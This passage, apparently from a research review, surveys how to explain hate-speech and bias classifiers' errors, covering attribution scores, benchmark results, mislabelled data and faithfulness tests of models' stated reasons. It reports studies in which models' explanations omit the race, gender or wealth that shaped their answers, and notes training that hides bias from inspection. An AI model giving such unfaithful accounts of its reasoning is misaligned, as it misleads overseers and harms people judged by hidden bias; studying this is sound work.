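The repair shows that reliance on group names caused many of the false positives, but not which ones. Finding out why BERT flagged a particular article still requires testing that article. The study also provides little evidence about false negatives, because the share of hateful posts found rose only slightly with the penalty and had varied by about seven points between ordinary training runs.

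### The limits of word scores

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) separates two ways a word can matter, which a single score can hide. A word is necessary if the label would change without it, and sufficient if it produces the label almost regardless of the surrounding text. It is reasonable for the word "Muslims" to be necessary, because an insult aimed at Muslims should no longer count as hate speech if it is aimed at nobody in particular. But the study found that the word could also be sufficient, so that classifiers flagged even neutral sentences containing it.

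Attribution methods also differ in quality. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compared 16 variants on hate-speech classifiers, including BERT and several prompted models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, they replaced the group mentioned with another, such as "black" with "white", and measured how much the label's probability changed. They then checked whether each method gave the group word a high score in the texts where the swap changed the probability a lot.

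The best methods did this well. For BERT, the most reliable was occlusion, which removes a word and measures the change in the output. For Qwen3-4B, a prompted model with 4 billion parameters, gradient-based methods worked better. They estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's numerical representation. But some variants of these methods did much worse, apparently because they also estimate whether a word made the label more or less likely. A developer who picks a method without testing it could easily get a misleading answer.

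Wang and colleagues also found that word scores were unreliable for choosing the least biased of several classifiers. They cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to assign little importance to group words, which hid the bias from anyone inspecting the scores. Even so, the scores identified biased predictions better than rationales written by language models did.

The study left out models that write a chain of thought, because their labels depended mainly on the reasoning they had written and much less directly on the original post. Word scores are therefore easiest to interpret for classifiers that answer without reasoning first. If a model reasons first, a score can show that its label depended on the sentence "this is a stereotype", but it does not explain why the model wrote that sentence.

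Some shortcuts also involve more than one word. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) examines whether three classifiers based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, label a text abusive whenever it connects a protected group with any negative emotion. "Many Muslims were frightened after the attack" makes that connection but is harmless. Scoring "Muslims" and "frightened" separately could miss the problem, because the shortcut depends on the combination.

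### What newer classifiers get wrong

Small fine-tuned models still compete well with much larger prompted ones. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection*, combined twelve English datasets into a benchmark of 46,781 texts. The fine-tuned models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The prompted models in this table received written definitions of bias and ten similar examples with their labels:

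| Model | Method | Harmless texts flagged | Biased texts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | fine-tuned | 29.9% | 8.2% | 90.8% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | fine-tuned | 20.3% | 7.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | prompted | 74.6% | 2.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | prompted | 55.7% | 4.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | prompted | 18.6% | 35.9% | 75.2% |

The F1 scores of the two ordinary Llama models are less impressive than they look, because about 70% of the texts in the benchmark are biased and a program that labelled every text "biased" would score about 82%. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.7% and the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B scored 82.2%. The false positives are more informative, since Llama-3.1-8B flagged three out of four harmless texts as biased even with examples. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to moderate chatbot conversations, had the opposite problem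 and missed many stereotypes that contained no abuse.

The fine-tuned models were trained on other texts from the same twelve datasets, so some of their success may come from recognising which dataset a text came from. DeBERTa-v2-XL scored 98.8% on the tweets from Latent Hatred, but the benchmark includes only the hateful tweets from that dataset, so a classifier that flagged anything in their style would score very well.

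Other results suggest this matters. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) kept the harmless tweets from Latent Hatred in its test. Its most accurate classifier on that dataset, a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model called Jasper, found 73.6% of the hateful tweets, and 74.2% of the tweets it flagged were hateful. That is only slightly better than BERT in 2021, though the two test sets differ somewhat.

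Group names also affect the result. Cheremetiev and colleagues gave another of their classifiers, based on the 7-billion-parameter model NV-Embed, the sentence "They are stupid" and then replaced "they" with various groups. The estimated probability of hate was 0.41 for "they", 0.53 for white people, 0.65 for Black people and 0.69 for Jews. An insult can reasonably count as more hateful when it names a group, but the gap between the groups is hard to justify from the wording alone. Comparing the scores was enough to find this gap, without an explanation from the classifier.

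Small classifiers also have trouble with texts that target two groups at once. Majumdar and colleagues had models identify which kinds of group a text was biased against. Even with a training method meant to balance the groups, RoBERTa-large's miss rate differed by 44 percentage points between texts aimed at both gender and sexual orientation and texts aimed at only one of them. The gap was 16 points for Llama-3.1-70B when it was given ten examples.

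The performance gap between explicit and implicit hate is widest on *ParsHate*, a dataset of 10,000 Persian tweets (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026). Fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3 and Gemma-3 scored an F1 of 84% on explicit hate. On implicit hate, LLaMA-3 scored between 3% and 4% (the study's text gives a slightly lower figure than its results table) and Gemma-3 scored about 6%. The two models detected only 3.7% and 5.0% of the implicitly hateful tweets.

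These percentages come from very few examples. Only 7% of the hateful tweets are implicit, or about 217 in the whole dataset and a little over 40 in the fifth set aside for testing. LLaMA-3 therefore detected one or two of them. The failure is real, but it may partly reflect how little implicit hate the training data contained, and it doesn't show that such models can't learn to recognise it.

Bokaei and colleagues attribute many of the misses to a lack of cultural knowledge. In one tweet, the writer asks clerics what colour of rope they would like. An Iranian reader would recognise a threat of hanging, but none of the words is hateful by itself. LLaMA-3 did worst on such cultural and historical references, with an F1 of 2%, compared with 4% for sarcasm and figurative language and 5% for other indirect hate. These scores are consistent with the explanation, but with so few test tweets, the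 differences could be due to chance.

GPT-5, a much larger model that the researchers only prompted, gives some further support. Implicit hate made up 22% of the hate it missed, compared with 31% for LLaMA-3, although GPT-5 was less accurate overall. It also flagged some harmless metaphors and sarcasm, such as a joke that the Iran nuclear deal was so good that people were still looking for its results. More background knowledge is evidently not enough to tell whether a sarcastic remark is hateful.

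Some errors are common to many models. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, prompted eight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, three of them small enough to count as small classifiers here. They then examined 260 tweets that all eight had labelled wrongly according to the dataset. Two of the researchers sorted these by hand:

- Offensive language, tone or stereotypes: 28%
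- Quotations and news reports: 25%
- Opinions: 21%
- Words taken out of context: 8%
- Sarcasm: 6%
- Religious content: 6%

Most false positives were in the first group. One was a tweet that harshly criticised Israel but, in the researchers' view, contained no antisemitic trope. Most false negatives were quotations and news reports.

Some of the most convincing diagnoses are among the 8% that involve words taken out of context. In one tweet, a typo turned "likes" into an antisemitic slur, and all eight models flagged it. They also flagged a tweet about a souvenir of the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose nickname resembles the same slur. Little else in either tweet could explain the label, and correcting the typo would be an easy way to check the first diagnosis.

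The other categories are harder to interpret. A post can contain a quotation that has nothing to do with the error. The sample also includes only tweets that all eight models got wrong, which excludes errors specific to one model and makes it more likely that a tweet lacks necessary information or has the wrong label.

### When the label is wrong

Dataset labels for social bias are often less reliable than the classifier's predictions, although people usually count any disagreement between the two as the classifier's error.

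*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined the well-known StereoSet and three other tests of stereotyping, and found that they often lacked a clear statement of what they measured. Many items were ambiguous or relied on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is and why it is harmful. The earlier example about Norwegians who ski everywhere has this problem.

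Latent Hatred also contains many doubtful labels. Three paid annotators judged each tweet, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of them. ElSherief and colleagues then had trained research assistants sort the 4,909 tweets labeled implicitly hateful into types, with the option of marking a tweet as not hateful. The assistants kept 4,153, rejecting about 15% of the labels that a majority of the first annotators had chosen. Hateful tweets can also be mislabeled as harmless. Cheremetiev and colleagues looked at tweets labeled harmless that their classifiers had confidently flagged as hate, and some seemed obviously hateful to them, including one that complained of "brainwashing" white people into accepting their own destruction.

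In the antisemitism data, annotators could look at attached images, links and replies, while the models received only the text. One tweet that the dataset labels antisemitic, but all eight models labelled not antisemitic, reports that a French broadcaster had dismissed a Palestinian journalist for supporting her people's cause and exposing Israel's crimes. Perhaps the linked page justified the dataset's label, but the text alone hardly does. Patel and colleagues found that in some false negatives the models' outputs included explicit requests for more context, and the researchers agreed that the models needed it.

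Annotators also disagree most on some of the texts that classifiers most often get wrong. Bokaei and colleagues measured agreement between their three annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful, but 0.51 for whether the hate was implicit and 0.43 for cultural and historical references. The annotators often differed in whether they recognised the reference. They settled such cases by majority vote and discussion, so each tweet has a single label that doesn't show the disagreement.

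Even a small share of wrong labels can account for many of a classifier's apparent errors. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 texts are mislabelled and that a classifier judges 90% of all texts correctly, with its mistakes unrelated to the labelling mistakes. It will misjudge 95 of the correctly labelled texts and correctly judge 45 of the mislabelled ones. All 140 will count as errors, though about a third are correct judgements. If the classifier's accuracy improves to 95%, that share rises to half.

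A classifier trained on the same dataset will also learn some of the annotators' mistakes, so the real share may be lower. Still, if someone asks a language model why a classifier missed the antisemitism in the tweet about the journalist, the model may explain a correct judgement as if it were a mistake. A reader who trusts the dataset would find that more convincing than the simpler explanation that nothing in the text alone was clearly antisemitic.

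## How can a stated reason be tested against what moved the model?

Most explanations of a label imply a prediction that people can test. If a model flags a post "because it insults women", removing the insult should change the label, or at least make the model less sure of it. Researchers make such edits and check whether the results fit the stated reason. They can also cut short or corrupt a chain of thought, but that only shows whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether the reasoning names the features of the text that mattered.

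### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a word that changes the model's answer, then check whether the new explanation mentions it. In one example, a model reads about a man in a black suit playing an instrument and has to decide whether "A tall person in a suit" follows. It answers that this may or may not be true, because not all men are tall. When the researchers insert "blue" to make it "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answers that the sentences contradict each other, which is reasonable, since the suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the word "blue", which changed the answer.

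To find such words, they trained a second model to suggest insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. They tested versions of T5-base, which has about 220 million parameters, similar in size to BERT. Across three tasks and four training set-ups, the insertions changed the answer for 57% to 67% of test items. In 49% to 88% of those cases, the explanation did not mention the inserted word.

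The researchers were looking for failures and would have found more with a longer search, so these figures do not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general. Some of the failures may also be false alarms, because an inserted word might draw the model's attention to another part of the sentence, which the explanation then cites correctly. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not test it.

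Their other test turns the explanation into a new input. One model had to pick which of two sentences violates common sense, "Giraffes have long necks" or "Monkeys have long necks". It correctly picked the second and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." The researchers then replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation, and the model picked the explanation as the one that violates common sense. Depending on the training set-up, 23% to 40% of explanations on this task failed in a similar way. A bias detector would be easy to test like this, because if it flags a post for implying that women are less competent, it should also flag the sentence "Women are less competent" on its own.

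A model can pass the insertion test without giving any useful information. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that an explanation that repeats the whole input will always contain the inserted word. A useful explanation has to mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They therefore insert many words, including some that barely matter, and calculate the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it. They measure influence as the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the insertion, *P*, and after it, *Q*:

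TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

The sum covers all possible answers *y*. In one example, Llama-2-70B was given a description of four horses pulling a carriage and asked whether the horses were scrawny. Adding the word "joyous" lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, a distance of about 0.70. The model's explanation was that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny, which is poor reasoning but apparently faithful, because it cites the word that changed the answer.

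The new measure can reverse the original test's ranking. Llama-2-70B's explanations failed that test 24% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 29% of the time on sentence pairs like the one about horses. But the correlation was only 0.08 on the common-sense questions, where the explanations repeated much of the input, compared with 0.41 on the sentence pairs.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) simplifies the calculation by recording only whether the label changed, so the score can also be computed for a classifier that outputs no probabilities. This simpler score predicts most of the variation in the original one. A model's expected score is still no higher than zero unless its explanations contain some information about which words matter.

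Another test asks the model to propose the edit. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, prompted models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to change a text just enough to reverse its label. Each model then classified its edited text in a new session, where it could not see the earlier request. If the label stayed the same, the model had been wrong about what would change it. Results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. Llama-2-70B's edits worked only for movie reviews.

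Madsen and colleagues discarded every text that a model had misclassified. They asked the model to edit each text so that it would get the opposite of the correct label, and a misclassified text may already get that label. To study errors, the test should instead ask for the opposite of the model's own label.

### Changing a concept

Explanations often refer to someone's age, behaviour or ethnic group. A text may express these in several places, so editing one word may not be enough to test the explanation. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change whole concepts instead in *Walk the Talk?*. In their introductory example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different skills. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations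 cited skills and age but never gender.

The method measures two things for each concept *C* in a question *x*. The causal effect, CE, is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes:

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over edits of Σ *P*′(*y*) ln[*P*′(*y*) ÷ *P*(*y*)]

Here *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question, and *P*′(*y*) is its probability after the edit. The sum, called the KL divergence, is 0 if the edit doesn't change the probabilities and grows as they change more. For gender in the nursing example, it is 0.70 ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74), or about 0.42.

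The explanation-implied effect, EE, is how often the explanations present the concept as an influence on the answer:

EE(*x*, *C*) = average over the original and edited questions of the probability that an explanation cites *C*

The EE for gender is 0 in the nursing example. In practice, Matton and colleagues calculated EE only from the original questions, partly because nobody would expect an explanation to cite a concept that had been edited out of the question.

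Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures across all the concepts in a question:

F(*x*) = Σ (CE − mean CE)(EE − mean EE) ÷ √[Σ (CE − mean CE)² × Σ (EE − mean EE)²]

A question's score is 1 if EE rises exactly in step with CE, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if EE tends to be higher for concepts with lower CE. Matton and colleagues score a dataset by averaging over its questions, because a single correlation across all the questions' concepts could be high even if the explanations ranked the concepts wrongly within every question.

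A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question, writes the edited versions, and reads the explanations to record which concepts they cite. Some edits remove a concept, while others replace it, for example by swapping the genders of two people. The researchers checked 50 of the edited questions on social bias by hand and found mistakes in 6%. In some of the faulty edits, GPT-4o had changed a concept in one place but not another, or had also changed a second concept.

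Fifty answers to each version of a question give only a rough estimate of the tested model's probabilities, and three or four concepts per question give a very rough correlation. Matton and colleagues therefore pool information across questions with two Bayesian models. For CE, they assume that concepts of the same kind, such as social identities, have effects of similar size throughout the dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. For F, they assume that the correlations are similar across questions, so the model pulls unusual ones towards the average. Pooling makes the estimates steadier, but each question's score partly reflects the other questions.

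### One question worked by hand

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who have signed up to help with a library's bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is "generally incompetent", which nothing in the text settles. GPT-4o's results were:

| Concept | CE | EE | CE − mean | EE − mean | Product |
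|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The men's tasks | 0.03 | 1.00 | −0.203 | 0.667 | −0.136 |
| The activity they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.203 | −0.333 | 0.068 |
| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.407 | −0.333 | −0.136 |

Before rounding, the products add up to −0.203. The squared deviations add up to 0.248 for CE and 0.667 for EE, so

F = −0.203 ÷ √(0.248 × 0.667) = −0.203 ÷ 0.407 = −0.50.

Every explanation mentioned the men's tasks, which had almost no effect on the answer, and none mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect. Pooling across questions raises the score to −0.34 because GPT-4o did better on most of the others. If the statistical model is right, there is a 90% probability that the true score lies between −0.92 and 0.28 (the 90% credible interval), so it could be negative or positive.

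The score can also be high when the explanations leave out an important influence. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question because the men's tasks had the largest effect on its answers (0.37) and its explanations always cited them. But wealth had an effect of 0.28, and only 2% of the explanations cited it. Those two figures are more useful than the score for finding out whether social class influenced the model.

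Scores are even less informative when no concept in the question has much effect. On one question, all three concepts had a CE of 0.03 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it scored 0.45, which must come from the pooling and from differences lost in rounding. On another question, GPT-4o scored 0.80 although no concept had a CE above 0.03.

### Hidden bias and hidden caution

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from a version of BBQ to which Turpin and colleagues had added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing. A model that picks someone because of a stereotype can cite this evidence instead. The models gave their reasons before their answers. The scores for the whole set were:

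| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.28 to 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.49 to 1.00 |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly sampled from their 30 questions, the order of the three commercial models stayed the same, but this does not show that the order would hold for BBQ's thousands of other questions.

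Five of the 30 questions had a clear answer in the text. For example, one described a driver who stayed in the car after a collision and asked who had stayed in the car. The three commercial models each scored 0.95 on these, because the people's behaviour determined the answer and the explanations cited it. The method can therefore identify faithful explanations, at least in easy cases.

On the ambiguous questions, some explanations left out a social bias that affected the answer. In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets and a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o picked the person asking about prices in 8% of its answers. When an edit made that person a Black man, the share more than doubled, but GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned race or gender. The bias did not always follow the usual stereotype. In the bake-sale question,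 GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was rich.

Other explanations left out what looks like trained caution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" to the bake-sale question and gave its ambiguity as the reason. But when the edit removed mention of the men's wealth, both models often picked the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. In the question about drugs, removing race and gender raised how often GPT-4o picked the person asking about prices from 8% to 95%. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that discourages answers about social groups. That is plausible, but they had no version of either model without that training to compare.

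The opposite mistake also occurred. Claude cited the people's identities in 54% of its explanations for the question about drugs, often as a reason for declining to answer. But it declined just as often when the question did not mention those identities.

These results make trained caution a more serious possibility in the earlier example of the skiing Norwegians.

Telling the models to avoid stereotypes didn't make their explanations more faithful. GPT-4o and Claude scored about the same as before, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.61, though the intervals again overlap. GPT-3.5 chose "undetermined" more often, so people's behaviour had less effect on its answers, but its explanations kept citing that behaviour.

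### Adapting the method to a bias detector

A bias detector labels a text instead of choosing between people. Its label has only two values, so a simple difference in probability can replace the KL divergence. Matton and colleagues note that this is the standard measure for such outcomes:

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over edits of |*p*(biased, edited text) − *p*(biased, original text)|

A fine-tuned encoder gives the same probability every time, so one run per edit is enough. With a prompted model, researchers would have to collect many answers or read the probabilities of the two labels. The concepts might include the group mentioned, what the text claims about it, and whether the writer endorses the claim or just quotes it. EE would come from the model's own chains of thought or, for an encoder, from an outside model's explanations. In the second case, F measures how well the outside model explains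 the encoder.

For example, the accordion classifier labels the post about the flute players and the biscuits harmless. Suppose an outside model always explains that the classifier missed the insinuation because it was too indirect. Stating outright that the neighbours steal food does not change the label, so the insinuation has a CE of 0 and an EE of 1. Replacing the flute with an accordion does change it, so the instrument has a CE of 1 and an EE of 0. The neighbours being new has no effect and appears in no explanation, so its CE and EE are both 0. The correlation between CE and EE is −0.50, the same as for GPT-4o and the bake sale.

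This result depends heavily on the edit. Deleting the flute would have changed nothing, because the classifier missed the post for lack of a particular word, and deleting text can't add it. Trying ten other instruments, including the accordion, would give an average CE of only 0.1. False positives are easier to study, because whatever triggered the label is in the text and an edit can remove it.

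Removing a concept can also fail because the rest of the text still implies it. Matton and colleagues warn that a model may infer someone's race from a name. A post about "people who go to that mosque" still refers to Muslims after an edit removes the word "Muslim". Replacing the group throughout the text is therefore usually safer than removing it.

Wealth should make no difference to the answer in the bake-sale question, but a post's label can reasonably depend on whether the post targets a group, so a large CE for the group isn't necessarily a fault. Swapping one group for another is more revealing. If the same insult gets a different label when it targets white people instead of Black people, and the explanation cites only the insult, the explanation has left out a bias in the detector.

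Matton and colleagues did not try any of this, and they did not compare explanations of right answers with explanations of wrong ones. A study of a detector's errors would need to do both.

### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, not whether the explanations are faithful, because the tests look only at outputs. A model might produce its answer and explanation through separate internal processes that happen to agree, or developers might have trained it to appear consistent. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. They include Matton and colleagues' method in this criticism.

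As evidence, they ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks and found that the tests often disagreed. On one task, the share of Llama-2-7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%. But some of these tests examine post-hoc explanations and others chains of thought, so they may have found different faults. GPT-2's results are more worrying because it hardly responded to the changes the tests made, and on several tests either all or none of its explanations passed.

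They propose their own measure, CC-SHAP, which needs no edits to the input. It uses the attribution method SHAP to score how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. They acknowledge that CC-SHAP, too, measures only self-consistency. For example, a model could rely on the word "accordion" for both its label and its explanation and still write that the post is about theft.

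Siegel and colleagues reply that editing the input does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If changing part of the input shifts the model's answer, the answer depends on that part, and researchers can test whether the explanation mentions this. They also doubt that looking inside a model is automatically more reliable, citing a method meant to extract knowledge from a model's activations that often picked up unrelated features instead.

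The objection is a good reason to distrust a pass, but a weaker reason to distrust a failure. When changing the race changes the answer and none of the explanations mentions race, the explanations have left out a cause, however the model produced them. Someone looking for the source of a classifier's errors also most needs to find failures of this kind.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked such tests on models in which they had planted the reasons for an answer. Suppose one copy of a model is given the false information that Berlin is the capital of France, and another that London is. Both will answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that names Berlin is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score,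 which random scores would do half the time.

None of the seven tests beat 50% by a statistically significant margin on all four tasks with both main models (7 and 9 billion parameters). The most reliable test, which rewords part of a chain of thought, scored above 50% in all eight cases, but the margin was significant in only five. A version of the insertion test with random words scored 0%, largely because of ties, which Zaman and Srivastava counted as failures. The test gives only a pass or a fail, so it usually gave the faithful and unfaithful explanations the same result. Tests with graded scores did much better. On one task, a test that cuts a chain of thought short scored 75% with graded scores and 3% without.

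This supports using correlations and probabilities, as Siegel's and Matton's methods do, though the study did not include Matton's. The planted reasons also worked poorly on one of the four tasks, so some of the low scores may not be due to flaws in the tests.

### Looking inside the model

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, try to answer the objection by comparing explanations with a model's internal activations. A second language model lists the concepts that an explanation cites. The researchers then check whether each one plays a part in the model's processing and score the explanation *e* of an input *x* as

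F(*x*, *e*) = cited concepts that matter internally ÷ all cited concepts.

To test whether a concept affects how a model classifies a text, researchers average the model's activations over texts that contain the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. The result is a direction in the activations that represents the concept. They gradually remove this direction while the model processes a text and measure the effect on the label's probability. If the effect is not statistically significant, they count the concept as unimportant.

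Unlike the other studies here, this one reports separate results for right and wrong labels. The models sorted news articles by topic and legal clauses by type, and explained each label afterwards. The table gives the average faithfulness of the explanations:

| Model | News, right labels | News, wrong labels | Legal, right labels | Legal, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
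| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Explanations of wrong labels were less faithful than explanations of correct labels in six of the eight comparisons, by 2 to 21 percentage points. This is some evidence that explanations are least reliable when people most need them. However, neither task involves social bias, and the gap on news articles is mostly small.

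NeuroFaith's score covers only the concepts that an explanation cites, so it misses omissions. In the bake-sale question, the men's tasks and wealth both affected GPT-3.5's answers, but its explanations cited the tasks and left out the wealth. Those explanations could get a perfect NeuroFaith score, whereas Matton and colleagues' method reveals the missing concept.

But internal evidence can help locate an error. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then recall that he was Swedish. When the Gemma models got such questions wrong, Bhan and colleagues could still read the correct intermediate answer from the models' activations in 44% to 47% of cases. In those cases, the models had probably failed at the second step.

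The same approach might show whether a bias classifier misses an insinuation altogether or represents it internally but doesn't use it. Researchers would need access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. They would also need labelled examples of each concept. Some could come from Social Bias Frames, whose annotators recorded which group each post targeted. But if most posts about a group are also angry, the direction for that group may partly represent anger.

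### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability measures what an explanation is worth to an observer, who can be a person or another model:

simulatability = accuracy in predicting the model's answers with the explanation − accuracy without it

If an observer correctly predicts 60 of a classifier's 100 labels without explanations and 75 with them, simulatability is 15 percentage points. It is negative if the explanations mislead the observer.

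In the version that Zaman and Srivastava tested, the observer reads an explanation and predicts the answer it came with. This is often too easy, because an explanation such as "the post implies that accordion players steal" gives away the label. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used a harder test, in which the observer predicts the labels of other, similar texts. An observer who believed that the accordion classifier reacts to hints of theft would wrongly expect it to flag the post about the flute players, while one who knew that it reacts to the word "accordion" would predict every label correctly.

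An explanation can help an observer predict a classifier's labels even if it names the wrong cause. Suppose a classifier flags posts about accordions, and all of those posts come from one angry forum. The explanation "the classifier flags angry posts" would predict the labels just as well as the true one, but a friendly post about accordions would expose the mistake.

The choice of texts matters even more when the aim is to explain errors. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, an observer who ignores the explanations and labels every text correctly will predict 90% of its labels. Explanations can then add at most 10 percentage points, and a small gain may be hard to tell from chance. Edited copies of the misclassified texts make a better test, because the observer has to know what causes the error to predict which edits will remove it.

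## What have the tests found when social bias is involved?

Most of the evidence about written reasoning and social bias comes from models that act on a bias, for example by preferring one job applicant to another. A bias detector instead has to recognise bias in someone else's text. But both can react to a group and leave this out of their written reasons. A model might pick an applicant because of her name, and a detector might flag a post because it contains the word "Muslim". A counterfactual edit, which changes only the group in the input, can test either one for this reaction.

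An omission is easier to interpret in hiring, though. An applicant's race should not affect the decision, so if it does and the reasoning leaves it out, the reasoning is unfaithful. A detector's reasoning can reasonably mention the group that a post targets whether or not the group's name triggered the label, so a mention is weak evidence of faithfulness.

Many of a detector's errors are also missed insinuations, which a search for hidden preferences won't explain. In hiring, researchers can't identify any single decision as wrong, and they see the bias only as a difference between two acceptance rates.

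### An early test

Turpin and colleagues did much of the early work in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added the weak evidence to the BBQ questions that Matton and colleagues later reused, then swapped it between the two people in each question. If a model picks the same person and cites the evidence both times, the evidence can't have determined the answer.

Another of their tests involved no social groups. According to *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed models' answers in up to 36% of cases, and the explanations never mentioned the order. The models are several generations old, and the order of options is an artificial influence that few people would think to mention. Researchers later looked for influences that arise in ordinary use.

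### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They used 111 real résumés and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest whether the applicant was Black or White and female or male. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination. The warnings worked in a bare version of the task, similar to those in earlier research, where four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters accepted Black and White applicants at rates within about 2 percentage points of each other.

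The gap grew when the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name, the job location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details were about Meta, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black applicants by 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

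The commercial models produced these gaps when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to write reasoning first, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Asking for reasoning evidently changed some decisions, but an employer could not rely on it to remove the gaps.

Karvonen and Marks then searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o read it. They found no mention of race or gender in any condition with a significant bias. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompt asked for only one or two sentences, and an explanation that short has to leave out most of what influenced the decision.

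A second check avoids this problem. Claude 4 Sonnet can write much longer reasoning, which its developer trained with reinforcement learning. In one condition, it accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's identity. Again, none of the reasoning acknowledged race or gender.

In Karvonen and Marks's example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and rejected "Todd Baker (He/him)" with the same résumé. In both cases, it listed long experience and an engineering degree as strengths, and a military background and poor formatting as concerns. For Williams, it called the skills transferable and the formatting a minor issue. For Baker, it said the same concerns meant that he "might not" be among the best applicants. A reader who saw only one of the two explanations would find nothing wrong with it.

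Some of the 63 changes may not have come from race or gender. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some decisions might have changed even if the name had stayed the same. The bias appears as more changes in one direction than the other, which doesn't show which decisions it affected. Explaining a single detector error is hard for the same reason, and would require running each version of the text several times.

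Karvonen and Marks also changed the models internally. They computed a direction for race from texts about Black and White people, much as NeuroFaith does for other concepts. While the model read a résumé, they replaced its activations *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The change moves every résumé's activations to that midpoint along *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. They did the same for gender. In the open models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1.

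In one version of the test, the résumés gave no names but listed membership of an alumni group. Models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige and in other ways, so race might not have been the reason. But the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised a race direction computed from an unrelated set of texts, which suggests that race was a large part of the reason.

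The same method could test whether a detector flagged a harmless post because of the group it mentions. It would not work well as a permanent fix, for the same reason that deleting group names made BERT miss more hate speech.

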